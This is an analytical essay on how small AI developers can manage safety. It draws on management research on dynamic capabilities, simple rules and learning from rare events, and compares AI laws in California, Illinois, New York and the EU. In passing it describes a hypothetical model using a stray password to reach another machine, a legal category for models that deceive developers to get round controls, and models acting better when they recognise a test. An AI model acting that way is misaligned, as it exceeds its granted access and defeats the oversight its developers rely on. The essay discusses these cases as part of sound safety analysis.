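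Kevill and colleagues dispute Teece's warning that capabilities held by individuals are inherently vulnerable, but they found that these capabilities become vulnerable when managers don't set aside time to use them. At the 40-person company, the chief executive might skip the framework to let the tester concentrate on the model, then ask her to help a major customer instead. Three case studies can't show how often this happens, and most small AI developers are larger than the firms in the study. Still, a company that relies on its experts should be able to show how many hours they spent looking for danger.

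Venkatesh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with surprise attacks*, interviewed experts about how small and medium-sized firms cope with unexpected moves by competitors. They treat enterprise risk management, a company-wide approach to risk, as a dynamic capability. They argue that a culture of risk management helps a firm develop its abilities to sense threats and respond. On this view, managing risk can be part of building capability. However, the study covers only competitive crises, so it is weak evidence about how well a small developer would manage a dangerous AI model.

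### Is the argument circular?

Critics have long said that the theory of dynamic capabilities is circular, because observers infer a firm's capabilities from its success and then use those capabilities to explain the success. It is easy to make the same mistake about safety. If a developer's only evidence that its team handles danger well is that nothing terrible has happened, the developer may just have been lucky.

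Eisenhardt and Martin reply that dynamic capabilities are specific processes, such as product development, that managers use to acquire, combine or shed resources. A process counts as a dynamic capability whether or not the firm prospers, so researchers can identify it first and then test whether it helps.

Eisenhardt and Martin also point out that effective firms tend to put people with different expertise on the same team and have them solve concrete problems together. In one study of 18 product development projects, the teams that did well visited customers together. Appointing people to liaise between departments was not enough.

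The reply works, but any company that uses the argument would have to say in advance which practices make it safe, because "we have excellent people" is circular without specifics. The 40-person company might say that it tests every half-trained model on new hacking tasks each week, and that two people investigate any surprising result within a day. An observer could check both claims before any accident happened.

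Some companies will find it hard to say specifically why their practices work. Eisenhardt and Martin quote the chief executive of a major biotechnology firm, who told one of them that it had the industry's best research process, "but we don't know why". A drug company can tolerate that while it keeps producing drugs, but an AI developer that doesn't know why its safety practices work can't tell which ones it must keep when it changes how it trains models.

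### Profit and harm

The theory's focus on competition is harder to overcome. Teece built the theory to explain profits, and the studies of drug and computer companies compared how well firms developed products, not how well they protected other people.

A business can afford many failures if one success pays for them. Suppose it tries ten products, each with an independent 20% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. Now suppose it releases ten models, each with an independent 2% chance of causing severe harm. The chance that at least one causes severe harm is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, and the harmless releases would not make up for that harm. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why frequent experiments can be excellent for profits and still be bad for safety.

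Companies also usually get feedback on poor products sooner than on poor safety tests. Customers complain about a bad product or leave, often within weeks. But if a test fails to reveal that a model can help with a cyberattack, the company may not find out until someone carries one out, and most of the harm may fall on people who were never its customers.

This objection weakens the advice to test early less than it weakens the rest of the theory. A team that tries out a half-trained model every week will probably learn more about what it can do than a team that waits for the finished version, whether the team wants to sell the model or contain it. But product developers who find something surprising usually have a commercial reason to act on it. If a tester finds that a model can break into a customer's network, acting on the discovery may mean missing the launch, and the research on fast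 markets doesn't show that a skilled team will act on it anyway.

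## The case for a few written rules and duties scaled to size

Some people favour something between a full framework and no document. Each developer would write a few rules for itself, such as "no model that scores above 50% on our hacking tasks goes to customers", and its legal duties would increase as it grew.

### Limits and priorities

A simple rule is a short written limit or priority that leaves all other choices to judgement. Eisenhardt and Martin give the example of the web company Yahoo, which formed alliances with firms that supplied services such as online greeting cards and party planning. Yahoo's managers followed two rules in making these deals. They could not sign an exclusive deal, and the basic service had to be free, but they could otherwise agree to almost anything.

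Intel's managers followed a priority rule that gave factory capacity to whichever chips earned the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon from which a factory cuts chips. When Asian manufacturers cut memory chip prices sharply, the rule led Intel to make fewer memory chips and more microprocessors, and it had become a microprocessor company well before its senior managers realised it.

A safety team could copy both kinds of rule. The 50% limit on hacking scores works like Yahoo's ban on exclusive deals, because anyone can tell whether a release would break it. Under a priority rule, the tester might start with whichever skill has improved most since the last model. Intel's rule about margins is also a warning, because it changed the whole company without anyone deciding that it should.

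Yahoo banned exclusive deals after its managers signed one with a major credit card company and regretted it. Yahoo lost some business through that mistake. An AI developer can't wait for a catastrophe before setting its limits, so it has to base its first rules on other people's mistakes or on surprises in its own tests.

### How much structure is enough?

In a study published in 1997, Shona Brown and Kathleen Eisenhardt examined firms that were developing several products at once. As Eisenhardt and Martin recount, firms with elaborate procedures, such as a formal review at every stage, finished products quickly, but the products often suited the market poorly. Firms without simple rules did just as badly, missing their launch dates and repeatedly solving the same technical problems. The most successful firms set priorities, limited the kinds of product they would consider and kept to deadlines,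 but had few other routines.

An AI developer could fail by working faithfully through a list of tests written for last year's models. It could also fail by inventing new hacking tests for every model, because it could then never compare one model with the next.

Jason Davis, Eisenhardt and Christopher Bingham explored the trade-off with a computer simulation in *Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (2009). A simulated firm meets a stream of opportunities, each with several features, and must match its actions to those features. Rules fix some of the actions in advance, and the firm improvises the rest. The more actions the rules fix, the more structure the firm has. Improvising takes attention, which is limited, and leads to mistakes, so a firm with very little structure seizes few opportunities. A firm with a lot of structure is efficient, but only when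 an opportunity fits its rules. Performance therefore peaks between these extremes.

A simplified calculation shows why adding detail to a rule does more harm when conditions are unpredictable. Suppose a rule works only if every feature it specifies turns out as expected, and that the features are independent. If each turns out as expected 90% of the time, a rule that specifies two features fits 81% of cases and one that specifies five fits 59%, a drop of about a quarter. If each does so only 50% of the time, the figures are 25% and 3%, a drop of almost nine-tenths.

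Davis and colleagues found that firms with quite different amounts of structure can all do well in predictable conditions. As unpredictability rises, the best amount of structure falls, and a firm has to get closer to it to do well. Too little structure also generally hurts a firm more than too much. This weakens the argument that a small developer should have no written rules because AI changes too fast. On this model, fast and unpredictable change is a reason to have few rules, but a firm that is unsure how many it needs should lean towards more.

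The simulated firms could lose only opportunities. A developer that also considers possible harm to the public would therefore have reason to accept more structure than was best for those firms.

The disk-drive makers' strict script came at the end of their process. Eisenhardt and Martin say this is common, because people have to coordinate many details quickly at that stage. Brown and Eisenhardt described product developers who experimented for most of a project but followed a closely scripted routine when moving from one project to the next.

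The 40-person company could do the same on release day. After three months of improvised testing, one engineer would go through a one-page checklist, confirming that this is the version of the model the tester examined, that the filters are on, and who is on call that night and whether that person can take the model offline. These checks require no creativity, but a tired team could easily forget one.

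Eisenhardt and Martin add that people easily forget simple routines, especially when a firm grows quickly and staff keep leaving. That is a good reason to write down even a two-line rule.

### What California asks of three developers

Legislators have applied a similar idea, imposing many duties on a few companies and few or none on the rest. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). It sorts developers by whether they have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and by whether they and their affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

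The table compares three developers using *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, written shortly before Newsom signed it.

| Duty | Over 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million | Over 10²⁶ operations, lower revenue | Under 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Write, follow and publish one, and review it every year | None | None |
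| Report on each new frontier model | Basic facts, plus summaries of risk assessments and of outside evaluators' part in them | Basic facts only | None |
| Risks from using models inside the company | Send the state a summary, normally every three months | None | None |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Same | None |
| Staff who report grave dangers | Protect them, and give them an anonymous channel inside the company | Protect them | None under this law |
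| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | This fine does not apply | None |

The developer in the middle column has to publish its web address and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on those uses. It can put all this on the information page it would publish anyway. These details don't show whether anyone tested the model for dangerous skills.

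More start-ups could fall into that column than lawmakers may have expected, because investment doesn't count as revenue. At Ricursive Intelligence's cost per operation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $680 million. Discovery Loop could pay for that from its $1.2 billion of investment, and the state would still not require a safety framework from it. Ricursive's own model is far below the compute limit, so the law imposes no duties on its makers.

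California requires big developers to have rules, but even the largest choose their own limits. The committee stresses that the state's bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they deal with catastrophic risks. Yahoo's managers, by contrast, had two definite rules.

The duty to report incidents covers frontier developers of both sizes, but it is narrow. Under the final wording, a developer whose model weights are stolen has to report the theft only once it leads to death or injury. An earlier draft, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025, would have required developers to report any theft of weights.

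One kind of incident counts even if nobody gets hurt. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The incident at the 40-person company, where a model logged in to a second machine with a stray password, probably wouldn't meet that description. So even if the company were above the compute limit, it probably wouldn't have to report its most instructive near miss.

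### New York, Illinois and the drafts in Congress

Illinois followed in July 2026. Its law covers models that bring in more than $500 million a year and take massive computing power to train (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, Associated Press, 2026). Developers of these models must write risk frameworks and undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the company follows its own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported before the signing. California's legislators had planned audits from 2030 but removed them from their bill. The Illinois law therefore puts more pressure on the biggest companies, and it doesn't cover small developers.

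In 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, that was tougher than California's in some ways. The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat offences, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act late that year after negotiating changes, so the figures in the final law may differ.

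An earlier New York draft would have covered much smaller projects, including some models that cost as little as $5 million to build, according to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a commentary from a libertarian think tank. A bill in Michigan would cover any company that had spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on a single model. Spending is a better measure than revenue for a start-up that has raised a lot of money but sold nothing. Reflection AI, which reportedly spends $150 million a month on computing, would pass Michigan's yearly threshold in about three weeks.

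Despite these differences, the state laws and bills share a focus on making developers adopt and publish safety frameworks, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* observes. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

Congress has produced only proposals. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft in June 2026 that would turn the three states' approach into federal law, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act.

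Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Under it, the Commerce Department could block a model only with a federal court's approval, and only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates objected that this would make dangerous models harder to stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws.

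### Shorter reports in Europe

The European Union sets its compute threshold at a tenth of California's and has no revenue test. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has extra safety duties. The rules for general-purpose models have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Ricursive's model used a little under half of 10²⁵ operations, so a somewhat larger successor could exceed the threshold.

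Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code. The EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) asks them to adopt a safety framework and to send the AI Office a report on each model before they market it. Its main concession to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and small mid-caps, the next size up, is that they may give less detail in the report if their size and capacity require it. They still have to write the framework, whereas California exempts low-revenue developers from writing one.

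In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added definitions of SMEs and small mid-caps to the AI Act by referring to existing Commission recommendations. An SME has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet of no more than €43 million. The corresponding limits for a small mid-cap are 750 staff and either €150 million or €129 million. A 43-person lab with a billion dollars in the bank could therefore count as an SME if it had hardly any sales and did not have to add a larger company's figures to its own.

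The regulation is in force, but it does little for small developers of the most capable models. Most of its relief applies to "high-risk" AI systems, which are defined by their use, such as remote biometric identification. For example, smaller suppliers of these systems can file simpler technical documents. The regulation does not change the safety duties for general-purpose models.

The regulation also removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice formal legal approval. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes its view. Developers can rely on a code it finds adequate, but following the code does not create a legal presumption that they have obeyed the Act.

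The code scales one duty to danger instead of size. It exempts a developer from the commitment to secure a model's weights if anybody can already download a more capable model. This makes sense because a thief would gain little, but it also means that the duty covers fewer models whenever somebody releases a stronger open model.

The code also leaves some room for organisational capability. It says that if a developer can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient means, others should recognise this as an advance. A skilled team with little paperwork could use that clause, but it would have to produce evidence that its methods work.

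### Does size measure danger?

Companies can fairly easily count their revenue and the operations used to train a model, and they can estimate the operations before training starts. A start-up needs to know whether a law will apply before it spends money on training, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has trained and tested it.

But neither number measures danger. Newsom made this point in 2024 when he vetoed Senate Bill 1047, a stricter predecessor that would have applied to models costing over $100 million to train. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. A year later he signed a law that places no requirements on developers below the compute limit.

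A working group that Newsom set up after the veto warned that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable" and cited DeepSeek as a small company with an influential and potentially risky model. The business associations CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association quoted that warning when they asked legislators to regulate by model risk rather than developer size. The argument could still be right even though some of their members are large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had the same duties.

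The compute limit can miss models that advance the frontier. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. California requires reports only on new models above the limit, so Anthropic would not have to publish reports on the models below it. Anthropic publishes them anyway, but another company might not.

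Kaplan's figures don't show that a 40-person company could build the same models. He also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and a developer needs it for experiments as well as for the final training run. A start-up that can afford one large run may not be able to afford the hundreds of trials a big lab uses to learn how to do it. Still, if leading models can fall below the line, being below it is poor evidence that a model is safe.

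The gap will probably widen. The Reason Foundation says that the efficiency of training methods has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take an eighth as many in four years, and no more than Ricursive used for its model in just under six. A fixed limit would then miss dangerous new models while still covering inefficient old ones.

California's legislators foresaw some of this. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions, and it can propose criteria based on what models can do. The definitions would change only if the legislature acted on the advice.

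Europe may have the opposite problem, with a limit that covers too many developers. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter in the EU AI Office's code assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the rules for systemic risk. In a statement published with an unofficial copy of the code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the limit of 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to consider raising the limit, using measures of model capability, or giving developers a quick way to argue that their model does not belong in the category. A low limit covers a larger number of dangerous models, but it also requires safety paperwork from many teams whose models are well behind the frontier.

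### The burden on start-ups

People who want to exempt small companies point out that compliance work doesn't shrink with the company. Three weeks of paperwork would take a quarter of the 40-person company's testing time in a release cycle, but only about 0.6% at a company with 40 testers. Where rules differ from state to state, a small firm may also have to pay a lawyer to find out which apply.

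In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a revenue limit of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and later amendments raised it to $500 million. Anthropic supported the final bill and its exemptions, arguing that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models. That assumption is less secure now than it was in 2025, given Kaplan's statement.

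The burden depends on the duty. An engineer could fill in California's short report in an hour, and the duty to report a serious incident takes little time unless one happens. Neither duty is a good reason to exempt a small company. A full framework with expert surveys and outside audits takes much more work, and it would be a poor use of a tester's time if the model can do nothing that existing open models can't. The Reason Foundation worries that even large developers' quarterly summaries could become a formality, since they have to file one when nothing has changed.

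The cheapest duties in these laws are also the least informative about danger. A model's release date and languages don't help anyone judge whether it can break into a hospital's network. Running the public benchmarks in the first stage of METR's template would cost a start-up somewhat more than writing the short report, but the start-up would learn far more. California doesn't require such tests below 10²⁶ operations. The EU requires many developers below 10²⁵ to document their models, but it requires testing for systemic risk only for models in the higher category. A small developer can therefore obey both laws without finding out whether its model is dangerous.

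## Can a team learn from experience to handle rare and severe events?

The tester at the 40-person company tries out a half-trained model every week, so she gets plenty of practice at spotting misleading scores. The company has never had to withdraw a model that criminals were using to attack a hospital, so she hasn't practised that. A small developer that relies on its people needs them to do both well, but they can learn only the first by repetition.

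### Three ways to learn

In *Deliberate Learning and the Evolution of Dynamic Capabilities*, Zollo and Winter (2002) describe three ways an organisation gets better at a task. Their 1999 working paper, *From Organizational Routines to Dynamic Capabilities*, explains the resources each one requires.

Of the three, experience accumulation takes the least effort. People repeat a task, notice when the result is poor and adjust, often without being able to explain what they changed. Articulation takes more effort because people have to stop work, meet and compare their views of what caused the result. Codification takes the most, since somebody also has to turn the conclusions into a document or tool, and the team has to keep it up to date. Making a practice formal also makes it harder for people to change later.

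Zollo and Winter point out that the more often a team performs a task, the more work it gives up by stopping for a debrief, so the busiest teams are the least likely to review what they did. A start-up a week from release is likely to skip the debrief for this reason.

Learning from experience without writing it down takes little effort, but it works only if the people who lived through earlier events stay, the organisation monitors its results well, and staff have strong enough incentives to look for a better method when results get worse.

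Good monitoring may be the hardest of these for an AI developer, because a flawed safety test can go unnoticed for a long time. Meanwhile, the tester has no reason to change her method and may even trust it more.

Hewlett-Packard and Corning both had long experience of strategic alliances. Corning chose not to write down how it managed them and relied on experience and apprenticeship. Hewlett-Packard built a database of its past alliances and asked for a written post-mortem on each. It summarised the lessons in a 400-page binder of criteria and pitfalls, and its alliance experts ran workshops that any manager could attend.

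Hewlett-Packard's approach took much more of its managers' time. Both companies seemed to do well, so the comparison doesn't show which approach is better, although Zollo and Winter note that Corning's was more vulnerable to staff leaving. Corning's apprentices also had a steady supply of alliances to learn from, whereas someone learning to handle the theft of model weights might wait years for the first case.

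### Why rare tasks favour writing

Zollo and Winter predict that codification becomes more valuable, compared with experience alone, as tasks become rarer and more varied and as their results become harder to trace to particular actions.

Both written and unwritten learning suffer when a task is rare, but unwritten learning is expected to suffer more, partly because people forget. Someone who remembers what worked a week after doing a task may remember only how it ended three years later. Writing lessons down also takes less work when the task is rare, because the team has fewer debriefs to hold and fewer updates to make.

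When past experiences vary, it is easy to apply a lesson where it doesn't fit. A company that has bought firms in many industries will find it harder to work out general rules than one that always buys its own competitors, and will have to think explicitly about which differences between the deals mattered.

Results are hardest to trace to a cause when many connected things happen at once. Suppose the 40-person company changes its training data, its filters and the model's instructions in the same week, and the model stops using stray passwords. If the team has to write down a cause, it will probably notice that it doesn't know which change worked, and it can then undo one change at a time to find out.

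Companies usually do the opposite of what the theory recommends. A bank has detailed written procedures for opening an account, which its staff do every day, but is unlikely to have any for buying another bank. Zollo and Winter think this is because managers judge a manual by how much people will use it and overlook what people learn by writing it. They compare this to drafting a research paper, which forces the writers to expose hidden assumptions. On this view, a manual for a rare task could be worth writing even if nobody read it afterwards.

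This is awkward for a small developer that adopts somebody else's framework. A founder who fills in METR's template over a weekend, or asks an AI model to write the framework, gets a document but does little of the thinking.

The theory is about rare tasks, but some of the worst dangers in AI are rare outcomes of a common task. Responding to a theft of model weights is a rare task, so the argument about memory applies directly. Releasing a model is a common task at a company that does it every 12 weeks. Its staff get plenty of practice but almost no feedback on whether their precautions would prevent a catastrophe, so the argument about tracing results is more relevant.

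### Evidence from company acquisitions

Most tests of this theory concern companies that buy other companies. Acquisitions are fairly infrequent, differ widely and involve many linked decisions in a short time.

Zollo and Singh (2004), in *Deliberate learning in corporate acquisitions*, studied 228 acquisitions in American banking. Banks that had put more of their know-how into manuals, systems and other tools got considerably better results from their acquisitions, while banks that had only made more acquisitions did not. Putting know-how into tools helped most when the buyer merged the two businesses closely, which is more complicated.

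Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, suggests why experience didn't help. Experience increases people's confidence and competence, but confidence can grow faster when results are hard to measure. He calls this a confidence trap. One of his examples is Banc One, which had a strong record of moving the banks it bought onto its own computer systems. At a Colorado bank that was already changing systems, Banc One tried to do both conversions at once, and a long period of instability followed.

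To test the idea, Zollo used a survey in which one senior manager at each bank rated its past acquisitions on a scale from "many problems" to "great". He compared the ratings with the bank's share returns, relative to those of similar companies, over the three years after each deal. For 167 acquisitions by 29 banks, the correlation was 0.06, so the managers' ratings were almost unrelated to how investors had fared.

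Banks that considered more of their earlier deals successful tended to do worse on their next one, especially if they had more experience. This effect was weaker at banks with more written tools, such as checklists, integration manuals and staffing models, and it disappeared at banks whose number of tools was one standard deviation above the average.

These results are striking, but they are based on the number of tools, not their quality or whether anyone used them. Good management may explain why some banks both wrote more manuals and made better acquisitions. The banking studies also appear to use the same survey of 51 banks, so they are not fully independent evidence.

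Zollo and Winter cite support from outside banking. In a study of about 1,000 American hospitals that were reorganising their work, those with written guidelines and coordination tools cut costs more successfully, but having reorganised before made no difference. A study of joint ventures found that discussing lessons helped as much as writing them down. If that is also true of safety, a good debrief might give a small team much of the benefit of written lessons at a lower cost.

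Experience does help in some circumstances. Zollo (1998), in *Knowledge codification, process routinization, and the creation of organizational capabilities*, found that unwritten learning worked when a bank's past acquisitions were similar. *Learning by Doing in Mergers and Acquisitions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022) describes a study of companies buying firms in industries other than their own. Companies that had already bought a firm in the same target industry had abnormal share returns 0.72 percentage points higher, worth about $2 million to the average buyer's shareholders. Experience of buying firms in other industries didn't help.

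*When do firms learn from their acquisition experience?* (Hayward, 2002) examined 214 acquisitions by 120 firms in six industries. Firms did better on an acquisition when their earlier ones had been moderately similar to it and had caused small losses. A small loss gives managers a reason to find out what went wrong and leaves the firm able to act on what they learn.

These findings suggest that the tester's experience is most useful when the next model resembles the last one, and that a developer would learn most from small failures. Its worst possible failures may be much larger, which is one reason to treat near misses as failures.

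### When written routines mislead

Heimeriks, Schijven and Gates (2012), in *Manifestations of higher-order routines*, also studied acquisitions. They argue that codification creates inertia, which makes a company less likely to adapt its methods to each deal. For example, a buyer whose manual calls for replacing the other firm's computer systems may replace good ones. They argue that successful acquirers therefore develop higher-order routines, which are practices that stop staff from applying a written routine where it doesn't belong. They developed this argument from qualitative research and tested it with a survey of 85 active acquirers.

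An AI developer could have a simple higher-order routine. Before anyone used the release checklist, two people would have to list how the new model differed from the one the team wrote the checklist for. If the old model only answered questions and the new one can run programs, they would know that half the checklist was out of date.

Castellaneta, Valentini and Zollo found in *Learning or inertia?* that companies with experience of merging businesses tended to repeat the same decision about how closely to merge them, and that this persistence was associated with poor results. A low level of codification increased this persistence, but a high level greatly reduced it.

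This is a problem for a small developer that hopes to get by with a page or two, since a short document might fix a habit in place without making anyone examine it. But Zollo and Winter also cite a study in which codification improved acquisitions up to a point, after which more of it made them worse. Together these results suggest that a 40-person company should review whatever it writes, but they don't establish how much it should write.

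### What the management researchers disagree about

Eisenhardt and Martin recommend simple rules and early experiments when a market changes fast and unpredictably. Zollo and Winter seem at first to contradict this advice, because they recommend more writing when tasks vary and their results are hard to explain, which sounds like much the same situation.

The two pairs mostly discuss different things. Zollo and Winter emphasise the benefit of thinking a task through on paper, while Eisenhardt and Martin warn about the harm of following detailed fixed steps in conditions those steps don't fit. A team can get the benefit without the harm by writing a thorough analysis of an incident and then adopting one short rule based on it.

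Echajari and Thomas (2015), in *Learning from complex and heterogeneous experiences*, argue that researchers have concentrated on how much a company should codify and neglected how abstract its documents should be. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the idea, but the password incident illustrates it. A concrete lesson from that incident would be "remove password files from the test machine", while an abstract one would be "check whether the model uses access that nobody gave it". The abstract lesson would still be useful if the next model found a digital key in an email or talked a colleague into logging in for it.

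Zollo and Winter are more hopeful than Eisenhardt and Martin that careful analysis of past experience can yield lessons that still apply in fast markets. They tentatively suggest that Hewlett-Packard's approach might suit fast-moving industries, but add that when change is also unpredictable, a company must repeatedly update even its ways of learning.

The acquisition studies can't settle this, because a bank that bought another bank knew roughly what it was getting, while an AI developer may not know what its new model can do until months after training it. That difference remains even though American banking changed a great deal between 1985 and 1995, as new rules let banks expand across state lines and many merged.

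The banking studies also measured financial performance, so like the research on product development, they don't show how well a company protects other people. The banks whose experience Zollo studied had each completed at least five acquisitions, but most small AI developers have never had a catastrophe, so they can't codify lessons from their own experience of one.

Even so, the theory's central prediction rests partly on conditions that banks and AI developers share, such as fading memories and results with many possible causes. The evidence gives a small developer good reason to write down what it learned from its last serious incident, but much less reason to believe that a detailed plan written before the company's first incident will work.

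### What a clean record can prove

If the 40-person company has released 12 models without a serious incident, its chief executive might cite that record as proof that the informal approach works.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) explains how to interpret a record like this, using small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Suppose releases are independent and each has the same risk, p, of a serious incident. The chance of n releases without an incident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. That value is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 22% when n is 12.

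If the risk were higher than 22%, a run of 12 clean releases would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The 22% is therefore an upper bound, not an estimate of the probable risk. The table shows how slowly this bound falls for a company that releases a model every 12 weeks.

| Releases without an incident | Time taken | 95% upper bound on the risk per release |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 months | 63% |
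| 12 | 2.8 years | 22% |
| 30 | 6.9 years | 9.5% |
| 100 | 23 years | 3.0% |
| 299 | 69 years | just under 1% |

Doctors often use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the bound at 3 divided by n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients. The exact formula is better for small numbers such as 12 releases, where the shortcut would give 25%.

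A clean record is also weak evidence that a company is careful rather than lucky. A company with a 1% risk of an incident per release has an 89% chance of getting through 12 releases without one, while a company with a 10% risk has a 28% chance. Out of 20 companies with the higher risk, five or six would probably have a clean record, and each might attribute it to the skill of its team.

A company would need 29 years without an incident to show from its record alone, with 95% confidence, that its yearly risk was no more than 10%, the figure Campos and colleagues use as an example. No AI developer could wait that long, so its evidence has to come mostly from other sources.

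Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue for using such outside evidence explicitly. They warn that the 95% bound seems cautious but can lead to bad decisions if someone uses it as the best estimate in a later calculation. They prefer to start from what is already known and update it.

Suppose comparable companies average one serious incident in 20 releases, and the 40-person company gives that rate the same weight as 20 releases of its own. Adding its 12 clean releases changes the estimate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 32, or from 5% to about 3%. This is more useful than the 22% figure, but it depends mostly on the starting assumption, so the chief executive would have to explain why those companies are comparable.

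The calculation also assumes that the releases are similar, but developers train new models to do more than earlier ones. If the company's first nine models were too weak to break into another machine, their clean records are no evidence about a model that can. Only the last three releases would then count, and the upper bound would go back up to 63%.

The releases are also not fully independent, because the same tester checks every model. If her methods have a blind spot, it affects all 12 releases, so they count as fewer than 12 separate pieces of evidence.

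The company may also have missed an incident. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm and for how long. If the company would notice only half of serious incidents, the bound after 12 releases doubles to 44%. Incidents are especially hard to detect in an openly released model because other people run it on their own machines. The latest release may also have been in use for only a few weeks.

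### Near misses

Serious incidents are rare, so a company can learn more by also studying near misses. The model that used a stray password to log in to a second machine did no damage, but the company learned from the incident how damage could happen.

People often find near misses reassuring. The experiments in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* showed that people judged managers who narrowly escaped failure differently from those who failed, and tended not to hold the managers with near misses accountable. Learning about a near miss also led people to choose a riskier option because the risk felt lower, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the odds.

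An engineer at the 40-person company could make the same mistake. She might remember that the model once used a password without permission and no harm followed, and so worry less when it happened again. The company may have escaped harm because the second machine was empty. Asking in a debrief what would have happened if that machine had held customer records would let the team judge how serious the event was.

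Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, review research on industrial accidents and conclude that companies could have avoided many of them by heeding warnings. Before the disaster at the Bhopal chemical plant in India, for example, there had been a leak and a warning from an investigative journalist. Warnings are much easier to recognise after an accident, and these cases don't show how many similar warnings weren't followed by accidents. Still, a company can't tell which of its near misses matter if it ignores them.

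Near misses can also help a company estimate its risk. Suppose it records six near misses in 12 releases and believes that one in 20 such events would become a serious incident. Its estimated risk is 6/12 × 1/20, or 2.5% per release. The weak point is the one-in-20 ratio. I invented it for illustration, and an AI developer would have little data for estimating the real one.

The count of near misses also depends on how willing staff are to report them. If the company encourages reporting, the estimate goes up even though the company may have become safer. If a manager rewards low counts, the count will soon fall because staff will stop mentioning odd behaviour.

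### Practice and other people's accidents

*Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two ways for an organisation to learn from events it rarely experiences. An organisation can examine each event in greater detail, or it can simulate events that haven't happened.

Airlines face the same difficulty because they have so few accidents. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) says that "learning only from rare events means that learning only occurs rarely." It suggests treating an unusual event as a detailed story instead of a single data point, and advises airlines to study how people do the work as well as how it turns out. For the password incident, that might mean asking why the file was there, how long the model took to find it, who noticed, and why nobody had noticed sooner.

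Simulation can let a team practise a rare task often. If the 40-person company holds a monthly drill in which whoever is on call takes a model offline, its staff get 12 attempts a year at something they might otherwise never do. They can time each attempt and discuss what went wrong. Unwritten learning is much more likely to work under these conditions, because people remember the last drill and find out immediately whether they succeeded.

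The company can also simulate situations in which a model might behave dangerously. It would need 69 years to make 299 releases, but a tester can leave a password in a file and run 299 independent trials with one model in an afternoon. If the model never uses the password, she can be 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of such trials. But a rate just under 1% would still allow almost 100 incidents in 10,000 similar uses by customers. The result also holds outside testing only if real use resembles the trials, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

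Drills and tests cover only what somebody has thought of, so a developer also needs to study what has surprised other companies. Marcus and Nichols report that the same sequence of events had happened at plants in Ohio and Switzerland before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A tester could read about another developer's incident and try to reproduce it on her own model. That would take a few hours and might reveal a danger that would otherwise take years to appear, but only if the other developer had published enough detail about the cause.

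The companies with most to gain from studying other companies' incidents may be the least inclined to do it. *A Carnegie perspective on intermittent risk taking in entrepreneurship* describes research on how railroads learned from train accidents. Railroads concentrated on their own experience when their results were close to their targets, and turned to other companies' experience after unsatisfactory results. A developer with 12 clean releases is likely to be satisfied with its results, so it would do better to schedule time for studying other companies' incidents than to wait until it feels the need.

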